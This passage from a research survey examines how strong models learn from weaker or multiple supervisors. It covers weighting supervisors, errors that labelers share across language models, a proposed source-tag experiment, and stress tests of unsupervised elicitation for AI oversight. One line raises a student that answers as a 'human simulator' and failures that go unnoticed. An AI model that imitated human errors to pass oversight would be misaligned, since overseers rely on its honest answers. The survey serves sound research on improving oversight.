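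Later work on ordinary distillation, where the teachers need not be weaker than the student, also supports choosing among teachers over averaging them. In *MOPD-Router* (2026), keeping only the teachers whose signals aligned with the student's at each token improved overall scores by 1.22 to 4.75 points over averaging all the teachers. Weighting the remaining teachers by how well they aligned added another 1.62 to 3.34 points. *Trust Functions* (2026) needs only one supervisor and estimates before training when to trust it. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) uses a weak teacher as a contrast to a stronger one.

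### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher

In Cui and colleagues' experiment with requests, TinyLlama was the second most accurate supervisor, but its student was the worst and scored below TinyLlama itself. BLOOM was the least accurate supervisor, but its student did better than TinyLlama's. With three runs per student, some of these differences could be chance. Sang and colleagues also found that more accurate labels did not produce better students. Combining predictions from different layers of one network gave more accurate labels than combining separately trained networks (71.9% against 71.4%), but students learned slightly less from the more accurate labels. They suggest this was because the separately trained networks were more diverse.

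This can happen because a linear student may filter out errors that it can't represent. Li and Cai give a formula for a student that filters them out completely. If aⱼ is the part of supervisor j's error that the student can represent, and wⱼ is the supervisor's weight in the blended labels, with the weights adding up to 1, then

student's error = A + ‖w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … ‖²,

where A is the error that would remain with clean labels and ‖ ‖² is the average square. Suppose one supervisor has a squared error of 5, of which the student can represent 1, and another has an error of 3, of which it can represent 2. If A is zero, the student's error is 1 after training on the less accurate supervisor and 2 after training on the more accurate one.

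The formula also shows when adding another supervisor helps. A supervisor with a large error can help if the part of its error that the student would absorb cancels the error the student absorbs from the others. An accurate supervisor adds little if the student would absorb the same error from it as from the others.

One teacher's answers can also be more useful to a student than another's when both teachers' answers are correct. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) compared 30 teachers across six student models and six tasks, using only answers verified as correct. The strongest teacher's answers were not always the most useful, and choosing answers that suited the student worked better than choosing by the teacher's strength. Most of the students were small, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to stronger students.

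### Identical labels, opposite weights

A developer would like to work out the best weights from the supervisors' labels. Li and Cai give an example in which that is impossible. Each input has three features, u, z and v, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. The two supervisors answer

g₁ = 2u + z + v and g₂ = −2u + z − v.

The truth is either ½u + v or −½u − v. The supervisors' labels are the same in both cases, so the student cannot learn from them which is true. The table shows the mean squared errors.

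| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Best weights for the student | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
| Student with those weights | 2 | 2 |
| Student with equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student with the other case's weights | 3 | 3 |

If w is the weight on supervisor 1, the student learns (4w − 2)u + z from the blended labels, since it can't use v. When the truth contains ½u, the best weight satisfies 4w − 2 = ½, which gives the 5/8. When the truth contains −½u, the best weight is 3/8. Equal weights are the safest choice without clean labels, because every method has an expected loss at least 0.25 higher than that of the best weights in one of the two cases.

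Even someone who knew the supervisors' errors could choose the wrong weights for the student by maximizing the accuracy of the blended labels. When the truth is ½u + v, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 make those labels most accurate, but weights of 5/8 and 3/8 make the student most accurate.

The size of the student's improvement over its supervisor is also a misleading guide to which supervisor to choose. In the same case, a student trained only on supervisor 2 reduces the error from 11.25 to 8.25, a clear example of weak-to-strong generalization. A student trained only on supervisor 1 increases the error from 3.25 to 4.25, but its error is still much lower than the first student's.

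A small number of clean labels can resolve the ambiguity. If only these two truths were possible, one clean label without noise would be enough to tell them apart. If the coefficient of u could be anything, the developer could estimate it by multiplying each clean label by u and averaging the results. With n clean labels, the expected extra error is 1/n, or 0.01 with 100 labels. More generally, choosing weights for m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 quantities, so at most four for five supervisors, however many features the student has. Training the student directly on clean labels can take far more of them, because the student has to learn the whole task from those labels.

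Randomly chosen clean labels may miss rare cases. If one kind of question makes up 1% of the inputs, 100 random labels have a 37% chance of including no examples of it. A supervisor that is dangerously wrong on that kind of question could still get a high weight.

These results cover only linear students trained with squared loss. For such students, training on blended labels gives the same result as training a separate student on each supervisor and blending the students' predictions. A tagged student that learned each supervisor separately would then be no more accurate than a student trained on a well-chosen blend of labels, though the developer could set the blending weights after training, once clean labels were available. A language model whose internal features change during fine-tuning could behave differently. Li and Cai's experiments are also all synthetic, so they don't show how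 often a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value to the student in practice. In one experiment, the correlation between the two was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did.

### Errors that more weak labels leave in place

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, studied a single supervisor and asked whether unlimited data would lead the student to the right answers. They treated a language model as a mixture of ways of answering, such as answering medical questions as a specialist or as a forum user. In their framework, the model can already answer correctly with the right mixture, so training only has to change the proportions.

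Plain training on weak labels fails to do this even with unlimited data. What the student learned in pretraining has the wrong proportions, the weak labels contain the supervisor's errors, and combining two biased sources generally gives a biased result.

A second method, label refinement, shows the strong model some of the supervisor's answers and asks it to write new ones. The strong model must infer which way of answering the examples represent. If the examples point to a specialist, but the model recognizes this only 90% of the time, it still writes a tenth of the refined labels as the forum user would. Somerstep and colleagues prove that this method also leaves an error that more data can't remove. They describe a third procedure that reaches the right answers, but call it idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

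This result means that collecting more labels from the same supervisor may not close the remaining gap. It doesn't rule out weak-to-strong generalization, and students in the experiments often beat their supervisors. Other theories show that plain weak training can succeed under different assumptions about the data and the student.

### The missing experiment with source tags

The training data in these experiments did not identify which supervisor had given each label. Li and Cai describe existing methods as combining, weighting or routing the supervisors, all of which happen outside the student. Tagging each label with its supervisor in a set-up like Cui and colleagues' would take little extra work.

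The experimenter could train five supervisors of increasing strength on correct answers and measure each one's accuracy against clean labels. All five would then label the same new multiple-choice questions. Each label would have a tag giving its supervisor's accuracy in words, for example "labeler accuracy: 60%", so that a value the student never saw in training would still have a meaning. The experimenter would then train five copies of the same strong model for the same number of steps.

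| Student | Labels | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged | All supervisors, with accuracy tags | Whether changing the tag changes the answers |
| Pooled | The same labels without tags | What the student gains without tags |
| Random tags | The same labels with shuffled tags | Whether any extra input would help as much |
| Best source | The strongest supervisor only | Whether the weaker supervisors' labels are useful |
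| Ceiling | Correct labels | What the student is able to learn |

At test time, the experimenter would first set the tag to the best supervisor's accuracy and then to 100%, a value that no training label was tagged with. A second tagged student could train without the strongest supervisor's labels. Setting its tag to that supervisor's accuracy would test a small extrapolation before the larger one to 100%. The experimenter should try the confidence loss with both the pooled and tagged students, because it might correct the same mistakes without a tag.

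The most informative test questions are those that every supervisor gets wrong. The supervisors score zero on these questions, so the performance gap recovered is the student's accuracy divided by the ceiling student's accuracy. Suppose there are 400 such questions and the ceiling student answers 240 correctly. If the tagged student answers 40 correctly with the best supervisor's tag and 160 with the 100% tag, it recovers 17% of the gap with the best supervisor's tag and 67% with the 100% tag.

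Such an increase could still come partly from guessing. If all the supervisors choose the same wrong answer out of four, a student that has only learned to avoid that answer would guess right on a third of the questions, or about 133 of the 400, give or take 20. With the ideal-labeler tag, the student would have to score clearly higher than this without becoming less accurate on questions that all the supervisors get right. Yes/no questions would be a poor choice for this part of the test, because a student could get a perfect score just by avoiding the shared answer.

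A good result with model supervisors might not carry over to human ones. Burns and colleagues warn that future students will probably know a lot about how people judge, which makes human mistakes easier to imitate than a small model's. Today's students have also read many correct answers written by people, and that knowledge may be easier to bring out than knowledge no person has.

To make the test harder, the experimenter could train all five supervisors to make the same human-like mistake, such as the rule from the "Alice" and "Bob" experiments that the largest city is always the capital. The supervisors would still differ in accuracy on other questions. The student would see many consistent examples of the mistake, and when the capital isn't the largest city, no tag in its training data would be paired with the right answer. If the student still named the true capital much more often with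 the 100% tag than with the best supervisor's tag, it would have outperformed its labelers on questions where they all made the same error.

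## Measurements of errors that labelers share

Suppose three labelers estimate a quantity as 12, 13 and 14. If the truth is 13, their errors are −1, 0 and +1. If the truth is 10, their errors are +2, +3 and +4. The labels are the same in both cases, which illustrates Li and Cai's point that a shared error leaves no trace in them. If t is the truth, eⱼ is labeler j's error and h is any number, then labeler j's label is

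t + eⱼ = (t + h) + (eⱼ − h).

Disagreement therefore shows only how each labeler's error differs from the average error. Here those differences are −1, 0 and +1 in both cases, but the average error is 0 in one and 3 in the other. Asking more questions doesn't help, because h can differ between questions. Adding more labelers doesn't help either if they make the same error.

A student trained with source tags can learn to answer 12, 13 or 14 depending on the tag, but the labels don't show which answer is best. If the truth is 13, the middle labeler's tag is best. If the truth is 10, the lowest labeler's tag is the best of the three, and an expert-minus-novice contrast that treats the lowest labeler as the expert and the highest as the novice gives exactly 10 at α = 1, since 12 + (12 − 14) = 10. If the truth is 13, the same contrast makes the answer worse. An ideal-labeler tag could lead the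 student to give any number, and the labels are consistent with any number being the truth, so the data can't show which tag setting, if any, is free of the shared error.

An assumption, such as that the labelers' errors average to zero, could separate shared errors from correct answers, but researchers can't confirm it from the labels. The practical effect depends on the size of the shared errors, which researchers can measure only on questions with known answers.

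### Separating shared mistakes from ordinary agreement

Raw agreement is a poor measure because accurate labelers agree whenever they are both right. Two labelers who are each right on 90% of yes/no questions and err independently agree on 82% of them. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this by computing

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

which is 0 for independent labelers and 1 for labelers who always agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted it to language models in a measure named CAPA. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of only their top choices. With n options and accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is

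a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1).

Two models that are each 70% accurate on questions with four options would be expected to agree on 52% of the questions by chance. If they always give one option all the probability and agree on 76% of the questions, their CAPA is 0.5.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure. Among the questions that two models both got wrong, it counts how often they gave the same wrong answer.

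Neither measure accounts for how hard each question is. Suppose two models are each right on 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones, and their errors are independent on every question. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, each model is 70% accurate overall, and the two agree on 70.5% of yes/no questions. The expected agreement for that accuracy is 58%, so error consistency is 0.30 despite the independence on every question.

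### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models tested on a second collection, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when their companies and designs differed.

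Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity increased with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the increase, so the mistakes of more accurate models seem to overlap more.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, challenged these results by reanalyzing the collections that Kim and colleagues used. When they allowed each question to have its own difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so a question that every model misses because of a shared false belief looks hard. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the correlation almost vanished, and it returned as they added other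 developers' models. They conclude that "measuring monoculture is hard precisely when monoculture exists".

A student receives the same wrong label whether the question was hard or the labelers had learned the same falsehood. The cause matters mainly for predicting whether another labeler would help. For choosing a labeler, the most relevant figure is how often all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that comparing models in pairs can't reveal this figure when there are three or more. The following invented counts, out of 100 questions, show why.

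| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each labeler is wrong on | 20 | 20 |
| Each pair is wrong together on | 10 | 10 |
| All three are wrong on | 10 | 0 |

A perfect choice of labeler would get 90 questions right in the first case and all of them in the second. Chen points out that the same limit applies to any method that outputs one of the models' answers, including voting. Sixty-seven models, many of them recent, were all wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition math problems. That is more than twice the rate Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, though the estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems.

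Three other papers report the same figure for smaller groups. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) used general exam questions, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used legal questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), models sorted items into categories such as "contradiction".

| Source | Number of models | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* | 37 | 1.3% |
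| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 1.6% |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 5.1% |
| Chen, math problems | 67 | 5.2% |

These rates are lower than the 10% in the running example, but a developer with only three supervisors should expect a higher rate than one with 67. Multiple-choice tests also miss some shared ignorance, because models can guess the right answer. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without options, all the models were wrong on 12.7%. But models that are all wrong don't always give the same answer, and some of the answer keys may be wrong.

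On Colombian law, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The nine judges also added less than their number suggests. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, n judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2.

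Numerical estimates most closely match the example of 12, 13 and 14. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models for rough estimates of 529 quantities, many times each. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been too high as often as too low on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65 when extreme values had less influence. Possible errors in the answer key, which affected 5.5% of the questions, explained little of this. The models were fairly small and could not reason at length, so stronger models might do better.

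### Mistakes that experts share with everyone else

People's errors may be less correlated than those of language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites earlier research that found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from a separate study.

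Some false beliefs are nevertheless common among experts. A well-known one is that people learn better when information comes in their preferred "learning style", such as pictures or speech. *Why educators endorse a neuromyth* explains that this belief confuses the format people like with the format they learn best from. *Dispelling the Myth* measured the percentage of people in three groups who accepted this and similar statements.

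| False statement | General public | Educators | High exposure to neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn better in their preferred learning style | 93 | 76 | 78 |
| Children have learning styles dominated by particular senses | 88 | 71 | 68 |
| Seeing letters backwards is a common sign of dyslexia | 76 | 59 | 50 |

Such beliefs can also last. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* cites a review of surveys from 2012 to 2020 in which educators accepted an average of 52% of false statements about the brain, with no sign of decline.

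A student that learned from these three groups would endorse learning styles under every tag. The group with the most neuroscience training is less sure than the public, so the expert-minus-novice contrast could reverse the answer only with α above 0.96. On dyslexia, where that group is evenly divided, any positive α would reverse the answer. But without outside knowledge, a developer couldn't tell whether the trained group's doubts were well founded.

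### Stress tests of methods that use no reliable labels

Developers who can't trust their labels might try two other ways to get the truth from a model. Unsupervised elicitation uses no correct labels and looks for answers that are consistent with each other. Easy-to-hard generalization trains the model on easy questions that people can check and relies on it to generalize to hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests of both methods were too favorable, and introduces data sets with three difficulties that those tests lacked.

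One difficulty is that another pattern can have a stronger effect on the model's answers than the truth does. In a test with math problems, the model had to pick the better of two solutions, and the prompt included a statement that a professor had reached the answer in one of them, chosen at random. This statement lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Changing one solution's punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense by less than 2. In another test, the model had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Almost every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

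A second difficulty is training data in which nearly all examples have the same true label. The researchers tested this with sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only easy-to-hard training with the larger of two models scored above 0.75 at ranking safe sequences above malicious ones, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.87. The imbalance didn't affect it because its training used only simple comparisons of which number is larger.

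The third difficulty is questions that have no right answer, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would be confident about math and uncertain about these questions. Some methods did well on the math, but all of them were about as confident on the political questions as they were on the math. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same team, reports that one method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

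Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. They combined many separate predictors, hoping that at least one would track the truth, and they mixed unsupervised methods with training on easy questions. Each remedy helped in some tests, but not reliably. For example, one kind of combined predictor avoided the confusion with political leaning but failed to separate sexually explicit comments from toxic ones.

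The results suggest what might happen when every labeler holds the same false belief. Several of the unsupervised methods search for a pattern that treats each statement and its denial as opposites. A consistent myth, or whatever the professor believes, fits that description as well as the truth does. Setting an ideal-labeler tag would also depend on the model picking out the truth from other patterns that fit, after training that had paired the myth with every known tag. The evidence is indirect because Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and probes, not fine-tuning on tagged labels. They also warn that such failures could go unnoticed, since developers would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

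### Knowledge from outside the labels

The argument about 12, 13 and 14 covers only what a student can learn from the labels. A student that learned in pretraining that the true value is 10 can recognize that all three labels are too high.

Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of supervisors and stronger students on 15 sets of language questions. Students trained on the supervisor's labels, without any tag, correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but that they could answer when trained on correct labels. But the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels were both wrong on an average of about 11% of all questions. Students also gained less when their mistakes before training resembled the supervisor's, which is a concern if capable models are becoming more alike.

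Pretraining therefore helps when the labelers are wrong about something but the student's pretraining text contains the correct answer. It helps much less when that text contains the same error. A student that has learned the correct answer may still answer as a human simulator.

### Labelers with different information

Suppose three people guess a dog's weight from the same photograph as 12, 13 and 14, and a fourth labeler puts the dog on a scale and reads 10. The fourth labeler doesn't share the others' error, so the labels now conflict. The same labels would also fit a weight of 13 and a faulty scale, so we need our knowledge of how scales work to justify trusting the fourth labeler.

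Li and Cai make this precise for supervisors whose labels depend on the truth in a known, linear way. Together, the labels then determine everything about the truth except what no supervisor can detect. A new supervisor helps if it detects something the others miss, even if it is less accurate overall.

Mixing models from different companies helps only a little. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than the average for teams of copies of one model. But none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Discussion didn't help much either. Copies of the same model answered separately, then saw one another's answers and revised their own over two more rounds. Their disagreement fell by 93%, but the error they shared was practically unchanged. Labelers who confer may therefore look more reliable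 without being more accurate.

### Answers that become known later

Forecasting can supply clean labels for questions that nobody could answer when they were asked. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 other people for four numerical predictions about the COVID-19 pandemic's impact by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were more accurate, but they still substantially underestimated the impact. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* notes that both groups' predictions were typically too low. A developer who had all these forecasts in April could not have told from them that they were too low, but by January the outcomes would have shown the direction and size of the shared error.

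Once the true answers to some questions are known, a developer can correct an error that recurs across questions. If the labelers' average was 3 too high on every question checked so far, the developer can subtract 3 from the next one. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried such a correction by fitting a straight line from the models' estimates to the true values on nine tenths of the questions and applying it to the rest. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by about 1.5% without the correction and by 4.3% with it. The correction removed the models' general tendency to guess too high, but not the errors specific to each question.

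Developers can also use clean labels to test whether an ideal-labeler tag avoids shared errors. If all the labelers are wrong on the same 5% of questions, a developer needs about 1,000 clean labels to get 50 useful test questions. If 100 clean labels reveal no shared errors, the rate of shared errors could still be 3%.

The questions that resolve may also differ from those the developer cares about most. The number of deaths by December will be known within a year, but whether a drug causes harm after thirty years will not. To apply a correction from the first kind of question to the second, the developer would have to assume that the labelers make similar mistakes on both.
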